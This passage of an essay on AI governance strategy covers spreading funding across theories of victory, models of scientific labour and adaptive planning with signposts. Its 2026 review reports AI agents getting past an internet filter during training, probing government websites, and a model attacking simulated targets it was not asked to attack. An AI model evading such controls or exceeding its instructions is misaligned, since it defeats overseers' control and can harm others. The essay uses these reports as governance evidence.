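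Pathways can also fail for the same reason, in which case spreading effort across them gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose three pathways each have a 50 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. Now suppose all three depend on governments being able to find the world's AI chips, there is a 70 percent chance that this is possible, and the pathways are otherwise independent. If each pathway still has a 50 percent chance overall, the chance that at least one works falls to about 68 percent.

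If a funder then added another pathway that has a 50 percent chance of success and also depends on finding the chips, the total would rise by only about 1 percentage point. A pathway with a 30 percent chance that doesn't depend on the chips would raise it by more than 9. The second pathway adds about eight times as much, despite its lower chance of success, because it can succeed when all the others have failed.

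Many AI governance proposals share a weakness because they rely on controlling hardware. Export restrictions, limits on training runs and inspections of data centres would all become less effective if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems with few chips. Barnett and Scher suggest studying how governments kept former Soviet scientists out of weapons work. That approach is attractive because it doesn't rely on hardware, even to someone who doubts that it would work as well as counting chips. A funder can check for shared weaknesses by listing the two or three events that would ruin each pathway and looking for events that appear more than once.

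### Communities that agree too soon

Philosophers of science have studied the related problem of how researchers with the same evidence can avoid all taking the same approach. Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying it with X-rays or by building models and guessing. Everyone agreed that X-rays gave an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist sensibly used them. They never found the structure because only guesswork could have found it, so the group would have done better if some of them had built models.

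Kitcher used the same curve as the example above, $1-e^{-kn}$ for $n$ workers, where $k$ measures how quickly a method responds to extra workers. He found that the community should divide its effort if it has many workers, if the methods respond quickly, or if one method is only slightly more promising than the other. He also found that selfish chemists could do better than high-minded ones. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, a chemist may prefer an unlikely method with few competitors to a likely one with many. Under some conditions, this preference divides the chemists roughly in proportion to each method's promise.

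AI governance has no comparable prize, and nobody may ever know which pathway prevented a catastrophe. Researchers mostly go where there are jobs and grants, so funders have to spread them across pathways, as competition spread Kitcher's chemists across methods.

His result also depends on the chemists knowing what their colleagues are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this by simulating 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, most worked on the harder project, which needed more people. When they could see only about half as far, most moved to the easier one. When they could see little more than a quarter as far, nobody worked on the harder project, because each scientist saw too few people nearby to make it look worthwhile. A public list of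 who is working on what could therefore improve a field's choices without anyone directing them.

A community can also abandon a good idea because of one misleading result. In the early twentieth century, some doctors thought bacteria caused stomach ulcers and others blamed acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory for decades. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria cause most ulcers. Researchers had good reason to believe Palmer, since his study was much larger than the reports that contradicted it.

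The case involves a trade-off between *exploring* and *exploiting*. Exploiting means using the option that looks best now, and exploring means trying another one to learn how good it is. Someone who always eats at the best restaurant they know will never find a better one, though trying a new place every night would mean a lot of bad meals. Exploiting is especially risky when people learn about an option only by using it. After ulcer researchers gave up on bacteria, few of them did the experiments that could have shown their mistake. Similarly, if every funder drops defensive technology because it seems slightly less promising than verification, nobody will produce the evidence that could change their minds.

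In 2010 Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case to motivate a model in which researchers repeatedly choose whichever of two treatments currently looks better and share their results. He found that groups in which everyone hears from everyone agree faster but are more often wrong, because an unlucky run of results can lead everyone to abandon the better treatment. When people hear only from a few neighbours, some keep using the better treatment long enough to discover its value. Stubborn researchers can have the same effect, but a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. Diversity helps when it is *transient*, lasting long enough to test the options and then ending.

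Poor communication helps less when one treatment is more clearly better than the other, so it would be a mistake to conclude that researchers should talk to each other less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of assumptions. Zollman's two treatments worked 50 and 50.1 percent of the time. With ten researchers each testing a treatment a thousand times per round, the benefit of poor communication was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and had vanished by 52.5 percent. The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With a hundred researchers, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time, in 20 rounds on average, while the poorly connected group always reached it but took 1,977 rounds.

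AI governance probably resembles the hard cases, in which researchers are few, evidence is thin and the options are difficult to tell apart. But it may also have too little time to learn a hundred times more slowly. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having some researchers keep investigating an option that looks worse, which preserves diversity while everyone still shares their results. *Better than Best* gives another reason not to rush towards the current favourite. In its simulations, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available.

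These models are a weak basis for deciding how much to spend on each pathway. Bedessem (2019) argues that models of divided scientific labour leave out so much that they may be of limited use for running research funding. They fit AI governance even less well, because the researchers in Zollman's model can try a treatment thousands of times and count the successes, while a moratorium might happen only once. The lesson about abandoned options is more reliable than the models' numbers, because it assumes only that people learn more about the things they work on. A funder can act on it by reserving a fixed share of its budget, perhaps a tenth, for pathways it doesn't currently favour.

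### The case for breadth in AI

In 2020, Dafoe argued for a broad portfolio in AI governance, starting from three pictures of what advanced AI might be like. In the first, one or a few systems become far more capable than people, perhaps very suddenly. In the second, an ecology of AI systems, some resembling agents and others resembling companies or services, can together do things that people can't. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and transforms society through many fairly ordinary uses.

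Each picture suggests different work. Someone who expects a sudden superintelligence should concentrate on the safety expertise and culture of the few groups likely to build it. Someone who thinks AI is like electricity will worry more about what Dafoe calls structural risks, where harm arises without anybody being malicious or careless. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, climate change and new forms of warfare, and no single person could have prevented them. One such risk from AI is that better sensors and image analysis could reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which would make that country more tempted to use them first in a crisis. Work on that risk requires people who understand nuclear strategy, who might have no contact with AI companies.

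Dafoe wasn't sure which dynamics would matter most, so he wanted the field to build connections across computer science, social science and policy. He accepted that giving some weight to every perspective makes it harder to set priorities, because there are many more possible projects to compare.

More than one of his pictures could be true at once, unlike the pathways in the calculation. A world might have to keep a superintelligence under control and also avoid a nuclear war. If safety required solving three separate problems, and each followed the same curve as before, an even split of three units would give a 25 percent chance of solving all three ($0.632^3$). Putting all three units into one problem would give no chance. Work on all three problems would then be necessary, and extra effort should go to the one in the worst shape, which may not be the one that seems most important.

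Dafoe recognised that progress on one problem can either reduce the need for progress on another or make that progress more useful. If developers competed less fiercely, they would have more time for safety and could manage with slower safety research. Better technical methods of verification would make diplomacy more productive. A planner needs to know which relationship holds before using either calculation.

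His argument for breadth was more persuasive when he made it than it is now for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. That person should give more weight to the first picture and has less time to train nuclear strategists in AI. They could still hire strategists who already know about AI and ask them narrower questions.

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, made a similar argument for technical safety research, proposing that the field cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI, since nobody knew how such systems would work. One assumption is how similar they will be to current systems. Researchers can learn a lot from testing today's systems if future ones are very similar, but may need to work from theory if they are not. Other assumptions concern whether people should state what they want from an AI directly or let it learn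 from their feedback, and whether a modular system, made of many separate parts, would be easier to keep safe than a unified one. Krakovna thought that researchers were neglecting modular systems, less popular algorithms, and the possibility that future AI would be only moderately similar to present AI.

On this view, a line of research can be worth funding because it rests on assumptions that nobody else is exploring. Her example was MIRI, whose research was controversial but relied on a unique combination of assumptions. The same reasoning favoured the weaker pathway that didn't depend on chips. However, it doesn't rule out bad ideas, because an assumption may be unpopular for good reasons. Her proposal depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too.

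Krakovna also suggested that funders could first reject weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. Reviewers tend to prefer proposals that look familiar, so a lottery would give unusual ones a better chance. A lottery works best when reviewers can recognise poor work but can't agree on which good work matters most. It would be a bad way to choose between projects if one could damage the others, since someone has to examine that risk before the draw.

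### Where people and money go now

To follow the rule, a funder has to know how much effort each pathway already receives. Public sources give a rough picture of the whole field but much less information about individual pathways.

The number of people has grown quickly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 45 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety, such as policy, governance and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff. If they were divided evenly among nine strategic visions, each would have only about 54 people, including managers and fundraisers. In practice, much of their work, such as advising legislators, doesn't belong to any single vision.

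The mix of work has also changed. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the field through events such as the start of a new research direction. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of these events between 2005 and 2013 to 6 percent between 2024 and 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. Event counts don't measure people or money, and a falling share of a growing field can still mean more work in total. But the shift is so large that researchers probably now give a smaller share of their attention to which overall strategy to pursue and a larger share to experiments on existing models.

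Some of that shift is sensible, because researchers in 2010 had no capable AI systems to experiment on and had to rely more on theory. The shift also fits Krakovna's reasoning, since the closer powerful AI gets, the safer it is to assume that future systems will resemble present ones. It would be more worrying if strategy work shrank because experiments are easier to publish and fund.

Labels can hide how much effort a subject receives. The same history traces work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. By one count, preprints about it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because it had gone from a speciality of safety researchers to standard practice. A funder that looked only at safety organisations might conclude that work on the method had stopped, when AI companies were doing so much of it that another grant would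 make little difference.

Figures from funders are even less informative about pathways. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations that the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for support in 2025. It puts about $34 million, or 86 percent of the funding, under AI and 7 percent under biological risks. This shows how strongly the fund favours AI over other dangers, but a moratorium campaign and a team working on defensive technology would both count as AI.

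Several funders may also support the same organisation. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having five supporters protects the group if one withdraws, and it may well deserve the money. But a field with five funders is less diverse than it looks if they all rely on the same advice and choose the same groups. Each funder should estimate what its grant adds to what the others give.

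Surveys of experts show what they think the field needs, not what it already has. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, six of the ten most promising technical areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part, and each rated only the areas they knew. As a result, the perfect importance score for the top-ranked area, predicting how abilities emerge as models grow, came from just three people. The survey also left out governance and policy.

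A ranking like this can create the crowding that the rule is meant to prevent. The survey asked what an additional $10 million would achieve in each area. If five funders read the results and each put $10 million into the top-ranked area, the last of them would probably achieve much less than the experts expected. The ranking is also based on answers from early 2025, and funding has shifted since then.

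None of these sources breaks down people or money by theory of victory, so a funder has to make its own count. It could list the organisations working on each pathway it is considering, ask them how many people work on it full time, and ask other large funders what they expect to support next year. The count can be rough. In the invented example, the next unit was worth twelve times as much on defence as on verification, so even a large error in the estimates wouldn't have changed the answer.

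### A diverse field of specialists

A field can cover many pathways even if most researchers work on only one. Suppose it takes two years to learn enough about a pathway to be useful. Over six years, someone who stays on one pathway does four years of useful work, while someone who spends two years on each of three does none. A field that divides its effort well will therefore consist mostly of people who specialize in one pathway, along with a few who know enough about several to compare them.

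People choosing a career often ask which pathway is most likely to be right, but they should also ask how much work each one already receives. In the example where verification already has three units of work, even someone who could do unlimited work on it would add less than 0.025 to the chance of success, while someone who could do only half a unit on defence would add 0.118. An exceptional researcher may do more than speed up existing work by finding an approach nobody else has thought of. Still, a person who is good at two things should usually choose the one that fewer people are doing.

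This means that some people should work on a pathway that they think is probably wrong. Kitcher distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it, and argued that pursuing a less likely theory makes sense only for someone who considers what the whole community needs. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently strong arguments against the theory that continents move. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it anyway, and it turned out to be right. Du Toit's belief in the theory helped, because it is hard to work on an idea for twenty years only for the community's benefit.

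Specialists' belief in their own pathway makes them useful to the field, but it may also make them the last to notice that the pathway is failing. A funder should therefore ask them about obstacles and costs, but ask people less committed to the pathway to estimate its overall chances of success.

Specialists also have to exchange the right information. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated two groups of scientists comparing rival theories of burning. In the older theory, burning objects release a substance called phlogiston and so should lose weight, while in its rival they take in oxygen. One group could observe only the gas that an object absorbed, and the other only its change in weight. When the groups shared what each theory predicted but not which theory they favoured, the gas group kept favouring phlogiston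 while the weight group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both came to favour oxygen.

The weight group happened to have the decisive evidence. If the more confident group had been wrong, sharing its confidence could have spread the mistake, much as Palmer's study did among ulcer researchers. Specialists should therefore explain what their confidence is based on. If an engineer reports only that a monitoring device passed its latest test, a colleague working on defence learns little about whether to switch. The engineer would help more by saying that the device works, that neither country's officials have agreed to install it, and that the engineer now gives the treaty a 10 percent chance.

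## Deciding when to stop exploring and commit

If a verification engineer gives the treaty a 10 percent chance, the funder must decide whether that is low enough to stop paying for verification. It will decide better if it chose a cut-off before anyone's job depended on the answer. *Adaptive planning* applies this approach to a whole plan. The planner starts some actions now, names signposts in advance, attaches a response to each, and reviews them all on fixed dates.

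### Signposts, triggers and lead time

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops a version of this for water management in the Rhine delta. It gives every action a "sell-by date", after which the action no longer meets the plan's objectives. The planner estimates these dates under several scenarios and draws the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with transfer stations where one action stops being enough and others can take over. The dates only need to be roughly right. For the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the Netherlands' fresh water, Haasnoot and colleagues expected the current policy to last about 30 years and modest improvements to add another ten. The map also shows which choices rule out others. If the government controls flooding with bigger pumps and leaves the lake at its present level, it can't also raise the lake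 to store more water.

They distinguish a signpost, which is the information to track, from its *trigger*, the value at which the planner acts. A trigger can lead to four kinds of response, which might look like this for the verification project:

- *defensive*, which protects the plan without changing it: officials misunderstand an inspection tool, so the engineers brief them
- *corrective*, which adjusts the plan: a government refuses to let the tool read companies' code, so the engineers redesign it
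- *capitalising*, which uses an opportunity: two leaders announce a summit, so the engineers bring a demonstration forward
- *reassessment*, which reopens the whole plan: someone trains a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, too few for inspectors to find

A signpost also has to give its warning early enough. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, calculate the last moment to decide by subtracting the *lead time* (the time needed to study, prepare and carry out the next action) from the sell-by date. If governments will need inspectors in 2030 and it takes two years to recruit and train them, a warning in 2029 comes too late.

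Early signposts tend to be less persuasive. Global sea level gives a clearer and earlier signal of climate change than flood damage does, but officials respond more readily to damage because they are responsible for preventing it. For AI, tests of a model's hacking ability come earlier than real attacks, so the funder should track both. The funder can also respond to a weak signal cheaply. When the Dutch government's flood programme saw signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it paid for more research and did not change its plan.

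Haasnoot and colleagues tried their 2013 method only on a simplified version of the Dutch problem. They also quote a warning that following a single plan over time can't prove a planning method works, because nobody knows how a different plan would have done. The warning also applies to the Thames plan, even though it has been running since 2012.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of gates in east London that closes to keep storm tides out of the city. Walls upstream of it hold back ordinary high tides. Rising seas will eventually overwhelm both, but nobody knows how soon. The Environment Agency therefore tied each major upgrade to a measurement. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds, with heights measured from the national reference level:

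| Measurement | Threshold | Work to finish before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the Barrier | 50 a year on average | Raise the upstream walls by 0.5 m |
| Water level at Southend with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year | 5.24 m | Raise the downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Water level at the Barrier with the same chance | 6.5 m | Upgrade or replace the Barrier, and raise the downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m |

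The limit on closures exists because engineers need time to maintain the gates, which become less reliable if they close too often.

The Agency originally set out four routes for the Barrier's future. It could improve the existing gates, or let four areas of marshland store floodwater so that the gates last longer. It could also build a new barrier downstream, or a barrier that could close on ordinary high tides and still let ships through its locks. All four begin with the same work on the existing defences, so the Agency could start in 2012 without choosing between them.

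The routes have since become seven options, because some could go in more than one place. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the chosen option must be operating by 2070, and design and construction take so long that the Agency must choose by 2040. Until then it needs rights to the land for every option, and land in the estuary is in great demand. A funder has the same kind of cost when it pays engineers to maintain a prototype for a treaty that may never be agreed.

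The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first check came soon after the winter of 2013–14, when the Barrier closed 50 times. It had closed more than ten times in only two previous years. According to its summary of the five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Agency nevertheless left the plan unchanged because the threshold was an average and record rainfall swelling the river, not a higher sea, caused most of the closures. It concluded that the winter was not part of an existing trend, though it was too early to rule out a new one. The Agency's ten-year monitoring review, also titled *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), still found no statistically significant increase in closures.

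The ten-year review did change the plan, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains. After adopting a higher projection of sea-level rise, the Agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. It kept 2070 as the date for the new or improved barrier but moved the choice of option from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It had been leaning towards two options, but new estimates showed that the costs and benefits of all the options were closer than it had thought. It therefore kept them all open and will compare them again by 2030.

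The Agency thus ignored a dramatic winter and acted on a less striking revision to its projections. It also made one of its main changes after learning how long its own work would take, which planners can easily forget to monitor. In AI governance, the equivalent would be discovering that an inspectorate takes four years to set up instead of two.

The comparison fails in three ways. Scientists have more than a century of tide records at Southend, while reliable measurements of AI go back only a few years. The sea also rises by millimetres a year, whereas an AI system could gain a dangerous ability between one test and the next, and signposts are poor at warning of abrupt changes. Finally, announcements don't affect the sea level, but governments and companies can easily produce events that look like progress. A funder should therefore prefer signposts that are hard to fake.

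### A signpost table for three theories

The table below applies the method to the three theories of victory. Its triggers are invented.

| Theory | Confidence rises if | Confidence falls if | Spending that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | By the end of 2027, the United States and China each let foreign inspectors test a monitoring method at one data centre | Neither has agreed to discuss inspections by then, or someone trains a dangerous model on too few chips to find | Up: hire more engineers and treaty lawyers. Down: keep two engineers and move the rest to defence |
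| Single controlled AI | Outside evaluators with full access find that two leading models in a row stay within their authorised limits | A leading model exceeds its limits again after its developer has added safeguards | Up: place security specialists in the leading project. Down: pay for independent evaluation instead |
| Defence | Utilities repair a growing share of serious software flaws before anyone exploits them, in two half-yearly surveys in a row | That share shrinks in two surveys in a row | Up: extend the repairs to hospitals. Down: move half the money to limiting access to dangerous models |

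Someone who writes the triggers after the events can make them fit, so the funder should give an outsider a dated copy beforehand.

The funder also has to judge how much an event should change its confidence. An event is strong evidence for a theory only if it would be much less likely were the theory wrong. Suppose the funder gives a 30 percent chance that a moratorium is achievable. It thinks a planned diplomatic meeting would go ahead 90 percent of the time if a moratorium is achievable and 75 percent of the time if not. If the meeting takes place, the chance rises to only 34 percent:

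$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.75} \approx 0.34.$$

If the governments cancel the meeting, the funder's estimate of the chance that a moratorium is achievable falls from 30 to about 15 percent. A meeting that everyone expected is informative mostly when it doesn't happen. Suppose a trial inspection has a 30 percent chance of happening if a moratorium is achievable and a 3 percent chance otherwise. Seeing one would then raise the funder's estimate from 30 to 81 percent.

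### The record of 2026

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November and had not taken place as of early October.

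The agreement shows that both leaders are willing to be seen discussing the danger, but not that either would accept a limit on AI or admit an inspector. Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier the same month. The trigger for the moratorium has therefore not been met. A funder could reasonably treat the talks as an opportunity and prepare its inspection demonstration, but hold off on hiring treaty lawyers.

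On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. Under it, companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, unenforceable in court, and puts no cap on what companies may train. Auditors would be useful under all three theories, so the signing does little to help a planner choose between them. A company delaying a model because its auditor reported something embarrassing would be better evidence.

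The companies' training pauses are more informative. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training and a hold on its largest planned training run that lasted until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced this to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not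 reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The pauses weaken one objection to the moratorium theory, that a leading company would never stop valuable work while competitors continue. But OpenAI stopped because of problems with its own systems, and it will decide for itself when to resume. Its pause is therefore weak evidence of whether it would stop for years at a government's request, or whether a rival country would.

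The same events count against the single controlled AI. OpenAI tightened its controls in August and still had another escape in September, which meets the trigger for lower confidence. Internal tests did catch the problem in GPT-6.1 before its release, but a plan that gives one AI system power over all the others needs much more reliable control than this. In the earlier scoring example, a larger American lead beat developer security only if the single controlled AI was more than three times as likely as a moratorium to be the right theory, which is harder to believe after September.

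The measurements relevant to the defence theory are so far mostly of attack capability. In February OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical". These are the company's own categories, but the British government's AI Security Institute also found rapid growth in cyber capability. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes one of the institute's tests. With its cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets it had not been asked to attack, by tampering with software they relied on. It completed the attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

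That result reflects both the model's skill and its tendency to exceed its instructions, so it also bears on the single controlled AI. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so the result doesn't show that they are losing. To judge the defence theory, the funder needs a matching series of data on repairs. If nobody is collecting that data, paying for the survey is a better first step than moving half the defence budget.

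### How the time left changes the answer

Forecasters disagree widely about how long planners have. At the short end, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, which tests AI systems, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. If that doubling rate holds, systems would manage a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) by spring or early summer 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

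The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports timelines at the long end. Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047. Both dates assume AGI arrives before 2100. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

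The two forecasts are partly about different events. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could do a month's worth of programming work in 2027, become dangerous soon afterwards, and still fall short of that definition in 2040. A planner should therefore ask when it will be too late to influence the important decisions, which could be long before AI meets anyone's definition of general intelligence.

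A simple model with invented figures shows why the answer matters. Suppose the funder has a 40 percent chance of choosing the right pathway today. Each year of exploring adds 15 percentage points, up to a limit of 85 percent, and the benefit is the chance of being right multiplied by the years left to work on the chosen pathway.

| Time left | Commit now | Explore 1 year | Explore 2 years | Explore 3 years |
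|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | **1.2** | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | **2.2** | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 8.0 | 10.5 | 12.6 | **14.5** |

With three years left, the funder should act on its best guess immediately, even though that guess is probably wrong. With twenty years left, it should explore for three years and then stop, because exploring longer teaches it nothing new. Exploring for even one year is worthwhile only if more than about three years and eight months remain. More generally, the funder should commit once no result it could get in time would change its choice.

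The same reasoning applies to influence. Suppose an adviser's influence grows by 20 percent a year, but the important decisions might be made before the year is over. If the chance of that is 5 percent, waiting a year makes the influence worth 14 percent more on average. If the chance is a third, waiting makes it worth 20 percent less. Waiting is better only when the chance is below about 17 percent. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view of how fast AI will advance should therefore ask the minister for something this year, while someone who expects the decisions to stay open into the 2040s can wait for a promotion first.

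Averaging these views works badly for a planner who can't decide between them. The average of three years and twenty is eleven and a half, and in the model the best plan for that period is to explore for three years. If the shorter forecast is right, the planner will finish exploring just as time runs out.

It is better to assign different people to each case. Those who already have access to officials or a nearly finished prototype can work as if there were three years left. People starting their careers and researchers working on basic questions can plan for twenty years. Each group needs its own signposts and deadlines. Otherwise a manager may judge the long-term researchers by what they produced this quarter, or let the short-term group put off its proposals until the evidence improves.

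### Changing course too often, or never

In September 2026, a funder who reacted to every headline would have moved money towards a moratorium when the United States and China announced their dialogue, and away from it days later when Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Each move wastes time, because the funder has to hire new people and the old team takes its knowledge elsewhere. If every change sets work back six months, a funder that changes course twice a year achieves nothing.

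A planner who keeps reversing their changes of mind is overreacting to news. For example, someone who becomes more hopeful after each summit and loses that hope within a month should have learned to expect the loss, so their hopes rose too much. A funder can check for this by listing its spending changes over the past two years and counting how many it later reversed.

The opposite error is to keep the same plan whatever happens. A sign of this error is that when a trigger is met, staff explain why it doesn't count, extend the deadline, or order another study. Each response may sound reasonable on its own, so it helps to look at several reviews together. An unchanged plan isn't proof of this error. The Environment Agency was right to leave its plan alone after the winter of 2013–14, and it could point to a threshold it had set beforehand and explain why one exceptional year did not meet it.

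Fixed review dates protect against both errors, because the funder can set most news aside until the next review but can't postpone the review itself. For AI, five years between reviews is far too long. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and more than 30,000-fold in five. A funder might check its signposts every three months and reconsider how it divides all its money once a year. Between those dates, it should move money only in response to a trigger it has already written down.
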